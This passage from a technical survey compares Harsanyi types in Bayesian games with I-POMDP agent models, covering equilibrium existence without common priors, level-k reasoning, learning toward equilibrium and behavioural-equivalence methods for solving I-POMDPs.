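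They start from an older example by Andersen and Jessen, which uses a shrinking sequence of subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, $A_0 \supseteq A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots$. No point belongs to all of the sets, yet each is spread out enough to carry a uniform distribution with total probability 1. Such sets have to be highly irregular and cannot be intervals. For each $n$, picking a point of $A_{n-1}$ uniformly and repeating it $n$ times gives a distribution over lists of $n$ numbers. These distributions agree with one another, but no distribution over infinite lists agrees with them all. It would have to put probability 1 on lists that repeat a point belonging to every $A_k$, and no such point exists.

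Heifetz and Samet turn this sequence of distributions into beliefs. Each fact in $S$ is an infinite list with one number from each $A_k$. They encode a sequence of facts $s_0, s_1, s_2$ as a situation in which $s_0$ is true, Ann is certain of $s_1$, and Ann is certain that Bob is certain of $s_2$. Distributions over longer sequences of facts then become Bob's higher-order beliefs. Bob's hierarchy is coherent, but no single distribution over facts and Ann's hierarchies produces it, so he has no type.

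A universal type space still exists. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, build it from the hierarchies that arise from some type in some type space, rather than from all coherent ones. Each of these hierarchies comes with a distribution from the type space in which it arose, so Heifetz and Samet do not need an extension theorem. In general, the resulting space leaves out some coherent hierarchies. These matter more for the foundations of the theory than for applied models, whose sets of facts are usually finite or made of real numbers.

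### Equilibrium without a common prior

The universal type space includes beliefs that have no common prior, but this does not guarantee that a game with such beliefs has an equilibrium. Most existence proofs assume a common prior, which critics regard as an implausible description of what people believe. In *Games with incomplete information*, Maschler, Solan and Zamir instead treat the players' beliefs at the time of choosing as part of the description of the game. When the set of possible states is finite, an equilibrium exists without a common prior.

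Kojevnikov and Song (2026, first posted in 2025) prove a much more general result in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games Without Common Priors*. Their condition, *absolute continuity of beliefs*, requires a single probability distribution $\nu$ under which the players' types and any unobserved facts are independent. Every event to which some type gives positive probability must also have positive probability under $\nu$, but $\nu$ need not be any player's belief. The condition always holds if there are only countably many types.

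They use $\nu$ as a fictitious common prior and adjust the payoffs to compensate. In the inconsistent version of the lamp game, the high-cost Bob believes that Ann's cost is 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.6 with probability 0.2. Let $\nu$ give probability 0.5 to each cost. Multiplying Bob's payoffs by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ when Ann's cost is low and by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ when it is high makes his expected payoffs under $\nu$ the same as under his real beliefs. Doing this for every type gives an ordinary Bayesian game with a common prior, to which the standard existence theorems apply.

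With infinitely many types, an equilibrium of the adjusted game may contain bad choices by types that have probability zero under $\nu$. Without a real common prior, there is no reason to ignore those types, so Kojevnikov and Song require every type to choose optimally. They replace the bad choices with best responses. This doesn't change the other players' expected payoffs, because all their types also assign probability zero to the types whose choices were replaced.

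They conclude that an equilibrium exists when payoffs are continuous in the players' actions and mild further conditions hold, such as compact action sets. With finitely many actions, continuity is automatic. In the inconsistent lamp game, the rule "pay if your cost is 0.1" is an equilibrium. The high-cost Bob expects 0.8 from waiting and 0.4 from paying, and the other three types face the same comparisons as in the independent case.

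Kojevnikov and Song also analyse a continuous version of such a game. Costs can be any number from 0 to a limit above 1, and each player has a bell-shaped belief centred on its own cost and truncated at both ends of that range. The two beliefs have different spreads, which rules out a common prior. If the spreads are wide enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player pays when its cost is below a cutoff.

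Absolute continuity fails when two players both see the same number from a continuum. Each type is certain of the other player's number, so $\nu$ would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many numbers, which no distribution can do. The same problem arises in an example by Ziv Hellman, where each player has uncountably many types and each type is certain that it faces one particular type of the opponent, with no two types certain of the same one. Each player has only two actions, but the game has no Bayesian equilibrium.

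Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier used Hellman's example to construct a game with finitely many actions, played on the universal type space, that also has no Bayesian equilibrium. A modeller who allows every possible hierarchy of beliefs therefore has no guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

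## Where the two kinds of type agree and differ

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi wrote in 2005 that their notion of type, once it covers interactions with other agents, "coincides" with the one in Bayesian games. They were using type broadly to mean all the private information that bears on an agent's decisions. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes intentional models as "analogous to types as used in Bayesian games", which is more accurate. Both kinds of type can hold the same information, but an I-POMDP agent needs no equilibrium to act, while a Harsanyi type generally does not determine an action without one.

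### Translating a frame and a belief

A frame contains transition functions, sensors and horizons, while Harsanyi's types contain payoff information. One can convert one into the other by treating a whole policy as a single strategy.

In the two-agent tiger game, suppose $i$ has two decisions left and $j$ has one. A policy for $i$ consists of a first action and a second action for each of the six possible observations, so $i$ has $3 \times 3^6 = 2{,}187$ policies. Agent $j$ has only three. For each pair of policies, $i$'s frame determines the total reward that $i$ can expect from each starting position of the tiger. The functions $T$, $O$ and $R$ and the criterion $OC$ thus combine into one payoff function. If $i$ is 95% sure that the tiger is on the left, three of the 2,187 rows look like this:

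| $i$'s policy | $j$ listens | $j$ opens the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right-hand door, then listen | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Listen, then open the right-hand door after a growl from the left, otherwise listen | 6.14 | −4.75 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 |

If $i$ believes $j$ will listen with probability above about 0.76, the best of these three policies for $i$ is to listen first and then respond to the growl.

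If $i$ doesn't know which actions or signals $j$ has, Harsanyi's method of giving unavailable strategies a very low payoff still works. The method can also represent subintentional models. An agent that follows a fixed policy without beliefs or preferences becomes a type whose payoff is highest under that policy, whatever others do. A model that plays heads 60% of the time becomes a 60% chance of a type that always prefers heads and a 40% chance of one that always prefers tails.

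The belief is nearly the same in both kinds of type. In an I-POMDP, it is a distribution over pairs of a physical state and $j$'s type. A Harsanyi type has a belief of the same form if the physical state and the agents' frames are included among the facts the agents are uncertain about. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also implicitly assume that an agent's beliefs of different orders are coherent, so an infinitely nested type corresponds to a point in the universal type space.

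### Updating, priors and depth

A Harsanyi type usually stays the same during play. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) analyses repeated Bayesian games in which nature draws the types once, before play begins, and a strategy gives an action for every combination of a type and a history. After a growl, a player in such a game has the same type and a longer history, while an I-POMDP agent has a new type and can forget the history. For a lone agent facing the tiger's doors, one Harsanyi type with its 1,024 possible histories of ten growls corresponds to eleven I-POMDP types.

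This difference does not affect what the agent should do, for the same reason that Ann can choose her rule for the lamp game before she learns her cost. But it matters to an observer who wants to know agent $j$'s type, because in the I-POMDP that type can change with every growl.

I-POMDP agents also don't need a common prior. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe their model as a subjective counterpart to the outside view of stochastic games, which are Markov decision processes with several agents. Agent $i$ may be certain that $j$ has no idea where the tiger is when $j$ is 97% sure, and $i$ can still work out its best action. Harsanyi's theory also allows such beliefs, although most applications exclude them.

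Depth of belief is a more substantial difference. A Harsanyi type has beliefs of every order, even in a space with four types, while a level-0 agent has only a first-order belief and a level-1 agent has only first- and second-order beliefs.

### What turns a type into an action

Suppose each agent has one decision to make. In a Bayesian game, the best actions for type $t_i$ are

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{s,\,t_j} \beta_i(s, t_j \mid t_i) \sum_{a_j} \sigma_j(a_j \mid t_j)\, u_i(s, a, a_j),$$

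where $\beta_i$ is the type's belief, $u_i$ is its payoff and $\sigma_j$ is $j$'s strategy. In an I-POMDP they are

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{s,\,\theta_j} b_i(s, \theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\, R_i(s, a, a_j).$$

The two expressions match term by term, and they differ in where the prediction of $j$'s action comes from.

A Harsanyi type includes beliefs about $j$'s type, but not the rule $\sigma_j$ that gives the action of each type of $j$. An equilibrium supplies that rule. Since $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ must be best responses to each other, they must be found together. In the lamp game with correlated costs, suppose Ann's cost is 0.1 and she thinks Bob's cost is also 0.1 with probability 0.8. With this same type, she pays in the equilibrium where low-cost players always pay, but not in the one where Bob always pays and she never does.

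In a finitely nested I-POMDP, $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)$ comes from $OPT(\theta_j)$, which agent $i$ computes by finishing each level before starting the next. Agent $i$ therefore never has to solve for two decision rules at once.

A Bayesian game can reproduce this procedure if its level-0 types believe that they face agents with a dominant strategy and each higher type believes that it faces only types from lower levels. In every equilibrium, a level-0 type then plays its best response to those agents, a level-1 type plays its best response to the level-0 types, and so on up the levels. Every equilibrium therefore prescribes actions from $OPT$, though types with several optimal actions may choose among them differently. A finitely nested type is thus a Harsanyi type whose chain of beliefs ends in an agent with a dominant strategy.

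Game theorists usually study infinite chains of beliefs. In the simplest case, both players know the payoffs, know that both know them, and so on. Each player has the same type $\theta$ and is certain that the other has it too. $OPT(\theta)$ depends on $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta)$, which in turn depends on $OPT(\theta)$. This circular equation can have one solution, several or none, so a type and the assumption of Bayesian rationality no longer always determine which actions are optimal.

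### Two games

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose A or B and receive these payoffs:

| | Bob plays A | Bob plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 1/3. In the third, each player is indifferent between A and B and earns only 2/3 on average.

A level-0 Ann treats Bob's action as noise. If she thinks he plays A with probability $q$, she expects $2q$ from A and $1-q$ from B, so she plays A if $q$ is above 1/3. With $q = 0.5$ she plays A, and so do a level-1 Bob who expects this and everyone at higher levels. With $q = 0.3$ she expects 0.6 from A and 0.7 from B, so she plays B, and so does everyone at higher levels. The value of $q$ assumed at level 0 therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach.

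They may also reach none. If Ann's chain of reasoning starts from $q = 0.5$ and Bob's from $q = 0.3$, she plays A, he plays B, and both get nothing.

With endless nesting, $OPT(\theta) = \{A\}$ solves the equation, because a player who expects A should play A. $\{B\}$ is a solution for the same reason. $\{A, B\}$ is not a solution, because the equal-probability rule would make each player expect A half the time, and A would then be strictly better. So the endless type doesn't determine whether A or B is optimal, whereas with finite nesting the level-0 assumption does.

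In matching pennies, the level-0 assumption never leads to an equilibrium unless it starts at one. Suppose level-0 players choose heads, and everyone else is certain that the opponent reasons one level below. The matcher wins if the coins agree and the mismatcher if they differ:

| Level | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
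| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |
| 5 | heads | tails |

Each entry is the best response to the other player's move one row up. The pattern repeats every four levels, so the actions never converge as reasoning gets deeper. A level-0 player who chooses heads 50.1% of the time leads to the same actions from level 1 upwards. If the probability is exactly 50%, everyone above level 0 is indifferent between heads and tails, and the equal-probability rule makes them all play the equilibrium.

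That rule gives the right answer only because the equilibrium happens to be an even split. Suppose the matcher gets 2 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, while the mismatcher still gets 1 for any mismatch. In equilibrium, the mismatcher plays heads with probability 1/3. The mismatcher is indifferent between heads and tails, so nothing in its own payoffs or beliefs favours 1/3 over 1/2. Instead, 1/3 is the probability that makes the matcher indifferent. If both players must split ties evenly, the endless version of this game has no solution.

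*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) uses I-POMDPs to model how people treat one another in exchanges. It notes that the solution of an infinite hierarchy need not be a Nash equilibrium, but cites conditions under which an equilibrium does exist in the infinite hierarchy, and others under which finite hierarchies approximate the infinite solution. People tend to reason at low levels of the hierarchy, around 1.5 on average. The paper treats the mismatches that keep people from equilibrium as interesting in themselves because it aims to study psychiatric conditions.

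### Finite depth without a level 0

A model can also limit how deeply players reason while keeping equilibrium as the link between types and actions. *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (Kets, 2014) does this by restricting the events to which a type can assign a probability.

Suppose two of Bob's types are both certain that the state of the economy is good. One thinks that Ann agrees, and the other thinks that she doesn't. In a Harsanyi type space, Ann can assign a probability to each of them. In Kets's version, she may be able to assign a probability only to the pair. She can believe that Bob thinks the state is good, but she has no opinion on what he thinks she believes. Kets says that such a type has depth 2. A level-1 agent, by contrast, believes that the other agent is not thinking about its beliefs. In Kets's model, Bob may reason as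 deeply as Ann does.

In an equilibrium, every type must play a best response, as usual, and must also be able to calculate its expected payoff from the other player's strategy. Kets calls a strategy *comprehensible* for a type that can make this calculation. Ann cannot make it if Bob's two types act differently and the difference affects her payoff.

Kets then asks whether a modeller could use an ordinary Harsanyi type space instead. The natural candidate is a *Harsanyi extension*, which generates the same beliefs up to the finite depth, makes this common belief, and adds beliefs at the higher orders. In every game, each equilibrium of the finite-depth space has a counterpart in its Harsanyi extensions. The counterpart's strategies do not depend on the added beliefs, so these beliefs give no player a new reason to deviate.

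Adding types with other low-order beliefs to a Harsanyi space can eliminate an equilibrium. In one of Kets's examples, a risky action gives a payoff of 1 if the state is good and the other player also takes it, and −2 otherwise, while a safe action gives 0. Two types assign the good state probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If everyone takes the risky action, these types expect payoffs of 0.7 and 0.4, so this is an equilibrium. Now add a pessimistic type that is certain the state is bad, and so plays safe. A second type that is certain of facing the pessimist also plays safe, however likely it thinks the good state is, and so does a third type that is certain of facing the second. If the two original types are further along such a chain, they play safe in every equilibrium, so the pessimist has the same effect as a level-0 player.

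The converse does not hold. For any finite-depth space in which beliefs just beyond those the players can reason about could matter, and any Harsanyi extension of it, Kets constructs a game in which the extension has an equilibrium with no counterpart in the finite-depth space. This happens because Harsanyi types can base their actions on beliefs that the finite-depth types cannot reason about.

Her example has four states, each with its own payoffs. In one state the players gain by choosing the same action, and in another by choosing different ones. Bob has two types that are both certain of the matching state but expect different actions from Ann, so one plays the first action and the other plays the second. One of Ann's types is certain of the mismatching state and certain that Bob is one of those two types, but has no belief about which one. Her expected payoff is therefore undefined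 for either action, so these strategies cannot form an equilibrium. In the Harsanyi extension she has a belief about which type of Bob she faces, and the same strategies form an equilibrium. Each player also has a third action that pays 1 if both choose it, and choosing it is an equilibrium in both versions. Without that action, the finite-depth version has no equilibrium.

A modeller who replaces finite-depth types with Harsanyi types will therefore find too many equilibria in some games. To exclude the extra ones, Kets keeps only the *finite-order equilibria*, in which strategies depend on beliefs of sufficiently low order. With a suitable extension, these correspond exactly to the equilibria of the finite-depth space.

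I-POMDP agents never face an incomprehensible strategy, because $OPT$ gives a prediction for every model that agent $i$ considers. This depends on each agent assuming that the other reasons less deeply than it does.

### The case for each link

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that an equilibrium may not be unique and does not cover opponents who depart from it. Both objections apply to the game with A and B. Even if Ann has settled on the equilibrium with A, it doesn't specify how she should respond when Bob has played B ten times in a row. An I-POMDP agent revises its belief about Bob and plays B once the probability it assigns to him playing A is below 1/3.

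Defenders of equilibrium can reply that the game itself doesn't supply this belief. The starting point $q$ determines the outcome, but the payoffs don't determine whether $q$ should be 0.5 or 0.3. A lower-level model may also predict a real opponent poorly. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows a player's level and starting point can win every round, while the equilibrium strategy wins half the time against anyone.

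Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi present their approach as a complement to equilibrium, and they accept that it requires agents to maintain and revise models of one another. Its success then depends largely on whether agents can correct poor initial models through revision. If agents who begin with different beliefs learn to predict each other, they may reach an equilibrium without having assumed one.

### When learning leads to equilibrium

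The 2005 paper left open whether I-POMDP agents reach an equilibrium, and of what kind. *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2006) proved that if the agents' initial beliefs satisfy a condition called *truth compatibility*, their behaviour comes within any chosen margin of a *subjective equilibrium* in finite time and reaches one in the limit.

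In a subjective equilibrium, each agent's plan is best under its own beliefs, and those beliefs assign the right probabilities to what the agent will observe. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose the staircase lamp breaks every day, and Ann, whose cost is 0.6, repairs it every day because she believes Bob never would. In fact, if the lamp stayed broken for one day, Bob would repair it from then on. Ann would do better to wait if she cares enough about later days, but she never waits and so never finds out. Her plan is not a best response to Bob's real strategy, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. What Ann and Bob observe is still the same as in a Nash equilibrium where Bob really would never repair the lamp.

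The 2006 result generalises one for repeated games from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). The players in that paper know their own payoffs, see one another's actions, start with subjective beliefs about the others' strategies and play best responses to those beliefs. If every event with positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has positive probability under each player's beliefs, the players learn to predict the future course of the game, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

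A stronger and simpler condition is that each player's belief contains a *grain of truth*. As Levy defines it, the belief $Q$ is then a mixture

$$Q = \lambda P + (1 - \lambda) P',$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of play, $P'$ is any other distribution, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can be very small.

In the game with A and B, suppose Bob always plays B. Ann initially gives this a probability of only 1%, and gives the other 99% to his choosing at random each round. After six rounds of B, her probability that he always plays B is 39%. She now expects him to play A with probability 0.30, so if she considers only the current round, she switches to B. After ten rounds, she is 91% sure that he always plays B. If she had started with 0% instead of 1%, she would always expect him to play A half the time, so she would keep playing A and earn nothing.

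Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion concerns approximate equilibria. For any margin $\varepsilon$, play eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of some *$\varepsilon$-equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, though the players may rotate among several such equilibria. Kalai and Lehrer asked whether play must also come to resemble exact equilibria, and Levy showed that it need not.

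Levy's counterexample has six players. In certain rare rounds, four of them wrongly give probability $\delta^3$ to another player choosing "left", and this error is enough to support an outcome in which each of the four plays left with probability $1/2 + \delta$ instead of $1/2$. With $\delta = 0.01$, an error of one in a million can shift their behaviour by one percentage point. Levy lets $\delta$ shrink from one such round to the next so that the sum of the $\delta^2$ is infinite but the sum of the $\delta^3$ is finite. The beliefs then keep their grain of truth, but an observer with the complete record could always tell the play apart from that of any exact equilibrium. Levy also constructs a repeated Bayesian game with finitely many types where the same happens.

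### Why the condition is hard to meet

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz found it difficult to demonstrate convergence computationally because they had trouble finding natural initial beliefs that also satisfied truth compatibility. They concluded that their results count somewhat against equilibrium as a solution concept for such settings.

When levels are finite, an agent has no model of an opponent at its own level or above, so at most one of the two agents can have the other's true type among its models. Both agents' beliefs can then be compatible with the truth only if some simpler model happens to predict the same observations as the true type.

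The problem remains even if the players allow for a wide range of opponents. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, explain an argument by John Nachbar using matching pennies with private payoffs. Suppose each player believes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and gives weight to every value from 0 to 1. After each round, a player's updated belief almost always makes one side of the coin strictly better, so the player chooses heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. When both players respond optimally to these beliefs, each behaves in a way that the other's beliefs exclude, because neither plays heads with a fixed probability.

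Foster and Young prove a more general result. In their illustration, the winner gets a prize, such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, that depends on how the coins fell, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose player 1 predicts that player 2 will play tails, and player 1's best reply is tails for certain. If player 2 predicts well, player 2 foresees this and plays heads, so player 1's prediction was wrong. For both to predict well, at least one of them must randomise, and a rational player randomises only if both sides of the coin have the same expected payoff. At any point in the game, a player could have reached only finitely many predictions from the history so far. If the players' tastes come from a continuous range, the chance that one of those predictions produces an exact tie is zero, so at least one player predicts badly in every round.

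That version assumes players who consider only the current round, but Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, whatever their beliefs and however they learn. In a class of such games, with probability 1 some player never learns to predict the other, and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium. Their result does not rule out regularities that an outside observer can see. Under fictitious play, for example, the long-run frequencies in matching pennies approach the equilibrium even though the players keep predicting badly.

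Some small sets of strategies do satisfy the condition. Wyeth and colleagues describe an example that goes back to Kalai and Lehrer, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cooperates until some chosen round, or forever, but defects permanently once anyone has defected. After a defection, each player is certain that the other will keep defecting, so defecting is the best reply. A player who expects the other to defect at round 20 may do best to defect at round 19, which is also a strategy in the set. Whatever weights the players give to the different rounds, their best responses stay within the set. But the example covers only one game, which the players already know, and a very narrow range of behaviour.

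### Attempts to supply a grain of truth

Wyeth and colleagues (2025) construct a much larger set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs over the whole set. They use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a given programme outputs heads with probability above one half, even when the programme itself consults the oracle.

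A programme that outputs heads or tails could try to contradict the oracle by querying it about the programme's own output and then producing whichever result the oracle reports as less likely. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so the programme outputs heads exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong. The oracle also breaks exact ties between a player's actions, so Bayesian players can end up randomising.

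If all the players use the same oracle and spread their beliefs over the whole set, each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. In a known repeated game with computable payoffs, their play then comes to resemble an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. This does not contradict Foster and Young's result, because there are only countably many computable payoffs, so a payoff drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of being computable.

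When the players don't know the game either, a Bayesian player may decide that exploring is too dangerous and never learn. For this case, Wyeth and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The probability that each player is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response then approaches 1 in every computable game.

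No programme can compute such an oracle exactly, but some can approach one in the limit. The shared oracle also resolves the regress for all agents at once by fixing one consistent set of mutual predictions. It therefore partly replaces the common expectation of one equilibrium, or the common level-0 assumption, used in other models.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same device but drops the assumption, shared by Harsanyi's games and I-POMDPs, that $i$'s prediction of $j$'s action does not depend on which action $i$ is about to choose. Its agents predict their own actions together with everything else, so they may treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

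In a Prisoner's Dilemma, let mutual cooperation pay each agent 3 and mutual defection pay each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An I-POMDP agent gains 1 by defecting whatever it expects the other to do, so in a single round it defects. Suppose instead that an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability $r$. It expects $3r$ if it cooperates and $r + 4(1-r) = 4 - 3r$ if it defects, so it cooperates if $r$ is above 2/3. An agent facing an exact copy of itself has $r = 1$, so it cooperates.

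Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to an approximate form of what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best under its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. Game theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what others will choose, and an agent that does not will defect even against its copy.

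The research proposal *Fixed points in mortal population games* looks for weaker requirements. It suggests replacing a single probability distribution with a set of distributions, so that an agent can leave parts of its environment unmodelled. The hypothesis that such agents learn better in repeated games is untested. The proposal also considers games between strangers who are drawn at random from large populations, die with some probability after each game, and are replaced by newcomers without experience. In a steady state, the opponents' moves look like independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is what the players in Nachbar's argument wrongly assumed about each other. Even an agent that only counts past moves can then learn a best response, and as lifetimes grow longer, steady states with such learners become Nash equilibria. This result requires populations so large that no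 single player's moves affect what later opponents have seen.

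## Different types with the same behaviour

An agent can predict another agent correctly without knowing its type, because many types lead to the same actions. In the tiger game with one decision left and the usual payoffs, an agent that is 95% sure the tiger is on the left should open the right-hand door. An agent that is only 70% sure should also open that door if its penalty for meeting the tiger is −20 instead of −100. Its expected reward for opening the door is $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$, which is better than the −1 for listening. Doubling every reward in either frame doubles the value of every plan, so the optimal actions stay the same.

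A modeller can treat types with the same behaviour as a single type, which makes I-POMDPs much easier to solve. But an observer who sees only an agent's actions cannot always work out its type.

### Grouping equivalent models

Two models of agent $j$, $m_j$ and $m_j'$, are *behaviourally equivalent* if they predict the same behaviour. Zeng and Doshi (2012), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, write this as $OPT(m_j) = OPT(m_j')$, where $OPT$ is a complete plan that gives $j$'s optimal actions now and after every sequence of observations it might make.

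Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006), in *Exact solutions of interactive POMDPs using behavioral equivalence*, used this relation to turn an infinite set of interactive states into a finite one. If $i$ knows $j$'s frame and knows that $j$ plans as if it were alone, an interactive state is a tiger position together with $j$'s belief, which can be any number from 0 to 1. But if $j$ has one decision left, only three ranges of belief matter: below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.9, and above 0.9. With two tiger positions, that makes six interactive states. If $j$ has two decisions left, there are five ranges, one for each of the five best plans, which makes ten interactive states. (The boundary points, where $j$ is indifferent, add a few more.) For any finite horizon, $j$ has finitely many plans, so the number of groups is finite.

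Agent $i$ needs one representative of each group, and gives it the combined probability of all the members:

$$\hat{b}_i(\hat{m}_j \mid s) = \sum_{m_j \text{ equivalent to } \hat{m}_j} b_i(m_j \mid s).$$

If $i$ thinks $j$'s belief is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.95 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and $j$ has one decision left, the first two models merge because $j$ would listen under both. The merged model has probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The probabilities are added separately for each physical state $s$, because $i$ may think that $j$'s belief depends on where the tiger is.

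Zeng and Doshi prove by induction on the number of steps that grouping behaviourally equivalent models of $j$ does not change $i$'s optimal plan. With one step left, a model of $j$ affects $i$'s expected reward only through the action it predicts, which is the same for every model in the group. With more steps left, equivalent models also prescribe the same plan after each observation, so they remain equivalent at the next step.

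The proof assumes that $i$ knows $j$'s frame. Zeng and Doshi note that comparing solutions also works if $i$ is unsure of the frame, but this needs care if $i$ is unsure about $j$'s senses. Suppose $j$ has two decisions left and believes with probability 0.8 that the tiger is on the left. Whether its hearing is 85% or 95% accurate, its best plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door after a growl from the left and otherwise listen again. If the tiger is on the left, $j$ opens the right-hand door with probability 0.95 if it has the better hearing and 0.85 if it has the worse. The plans are identical, but $i$'s predictions of $j$'s actions differ, so $i$ should not merge the two models.

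### Pruning further

Agent $i$ has to solve the models to find out which are equivalent, and their number grows during play. If $i$ starts with $|M_0|$ models, there can be up to $|M_0| (|A_j||\Omega_j|)^t$ after $t$ steps.

Zeng and Doshi avoid generating most of these models. They solve the initial models and merge identical parts of the resulting plans into a graph. They then update a model only if the update leads to a plan that no earlier update has reached. Otherwise, they transfer its probability to the existing equivalent model. In one of their examples, $j$'s initial belief is 0.01, 0.05 or 0.5. Updating each of these on a growl from either side would produce six models, with only three distinct plans among them.

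This method is exact if $i$ solves all the initial models. To save time, Zeng and Doshi solve a random selection, plus any model whose belief is further than $\epsilon$ from every belief in that selection. They give each remaining model the plan of the solved model with the nearest belief. This is often harmless, because nearby beliefs tend to lead to the same plan, but close beliefs are much weaker evidence of equivalence when the frames differ.

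*Action equivalence* is a coarser grouping that merges all models that prescribe the same action at the current step, even if they differ later. There are at most as many groups as $j$ has actions, so the tiger game never needs more than six interactive states. However, members of a group may react differently to the same observation. If $j$ has two decisions left, it listens at a belief of 0.5 and at a belief of 0.7. After a growl from the left, it opens the right-hand door only in the second case. Agent $i$ therefore needs to know what share of the listening group will open the door, and that share may depend on where the tiger is.

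*Speeding Up Exact Solutions of Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams Using Action Equivalence* (2009), by the same two researchers, called the method exact. Their later paper limits this claim to cases where the share is the same in every physical state. Otherwise they average it over the states, and $i$ may then expect sequences of actions that no model of $j$ would produce.

They timed the methods on the two-agent tiger game, using a computer with 2 GB of memory. They tuned the two approximate methods so that their solutions were of similar quality:

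| Level of $i$ and horizon | No grouping | Equivalent models grouped | Selective updating, some models unsolved | Action equivalence, some models unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, 4 steps | 5.8 s | 0.47 s | 0.13 s | 0.42 s |
| Level 1, 8 steps | Out of memory | 10.5 s | 1.27 s | 1.64 s |
| Level 1, 14 steps | Out of memory | 2 h 4 min | 15 min 6 s | 15 min 15 s |
| Level 2, 3 steps | 3 min 24 s | 11 s | 4.6 s | 3.1 s |
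| Level 2, 10 steps | Out of memory | 2 h 48 min | 27 min 36 s | 16 min 54 s |

Action equivalence helps most at level 2, where each model of $j$ is an I-POMDP and slow to solve. In a five-step problem with two other agents instead of one, grouping equivalent models cut the time from 72.6 to 10.5 seconds.

How much grouping models helps depends on the problem. In a simulation where an unmanned aircraft hunts a fugitive on a 3-by-3 grid, 30 models of the fugitive fell into 16 groups, a much smaller reduction than in the tiger game. Action equivalence also lost more reward here than in the tiger game. On a 5-by-5 grid with six steps, it earned only about 60% as much reward as selective updating. It was much faster, though, taking about 42 minutes with eight steps, compared with more than 11 hours for selective updating.

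Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2012), in *Improved Use of Partial Policies for Identifying Behavioral Equivalence*, compare partial plans instead of complete ones. Two models that prescribe the same actions for a few steps and then have nearly the same beliefs will probably go on behaving alike, because $j$'s later behaviour depends only on its belief. The method follows each sequence of observations only until the two beliefs are within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of each other. It solved the tiger game for 20 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the exact method could not get that far. In simulations, the average rewards approached those of the exact method as $\epsilon$ shrank.

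The theoretical guarantee behind these results is weak. The published bound on the error in $j$'s value is $(R_j^{max} - R_j^{min})(T - q) \times 2\epsilon$, where $T$ is the horizon and $q$ is the number of steps compared. For the tiger game with eight steps, two of them compared, and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this allows an error of 264, although $j$ can earn at most 80. The derivation also uses $2\epsilon$ where Pinsker's inequality gives $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, so the correct bound is even looser.

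### How much of a Harsanyi type matters

Game theorists have similarly asked how much of a Harsanyi type one can discard without changing the actions it might take. The answer depends on whether the game is fixed in advance.

*Interim correlated rationalizability* (ICR) is one way to define what a type might do without assuming equilibrium. It starts with all of each type's actions and removes some in rounds. An action survives a round if it is a best reply to some belief that agrees with the type's beliefs about the facts and the others' types, and in which the others use only actions that survived the previous round. "Correlated" means that the others' actions may vary with the facts in ways that their types do not explain. A type's ICR actions are those that survive every round.

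Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris proved in 2007 that two types have the same ICR actions in every game exactly when they have the same belief hierarchy. They also showed that the actions surviving round $m$ depend only on the type's beliefs up to order $m$. So if two types differ only in their twentieth-order beliefs, as two of Ann's types in the email game do, they have different ICR actions in some game. A modeller who wants a description that works for all games must therefore keep the whole hierarchy.

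Fixing one finite game changes this. *Strategic Type Spaces* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) gives an example with two players, two actions and two states. In the good state, each player gets 1 if both choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In the bad state, action *b* gives each player 1 more than *a*, whatever the other player does.

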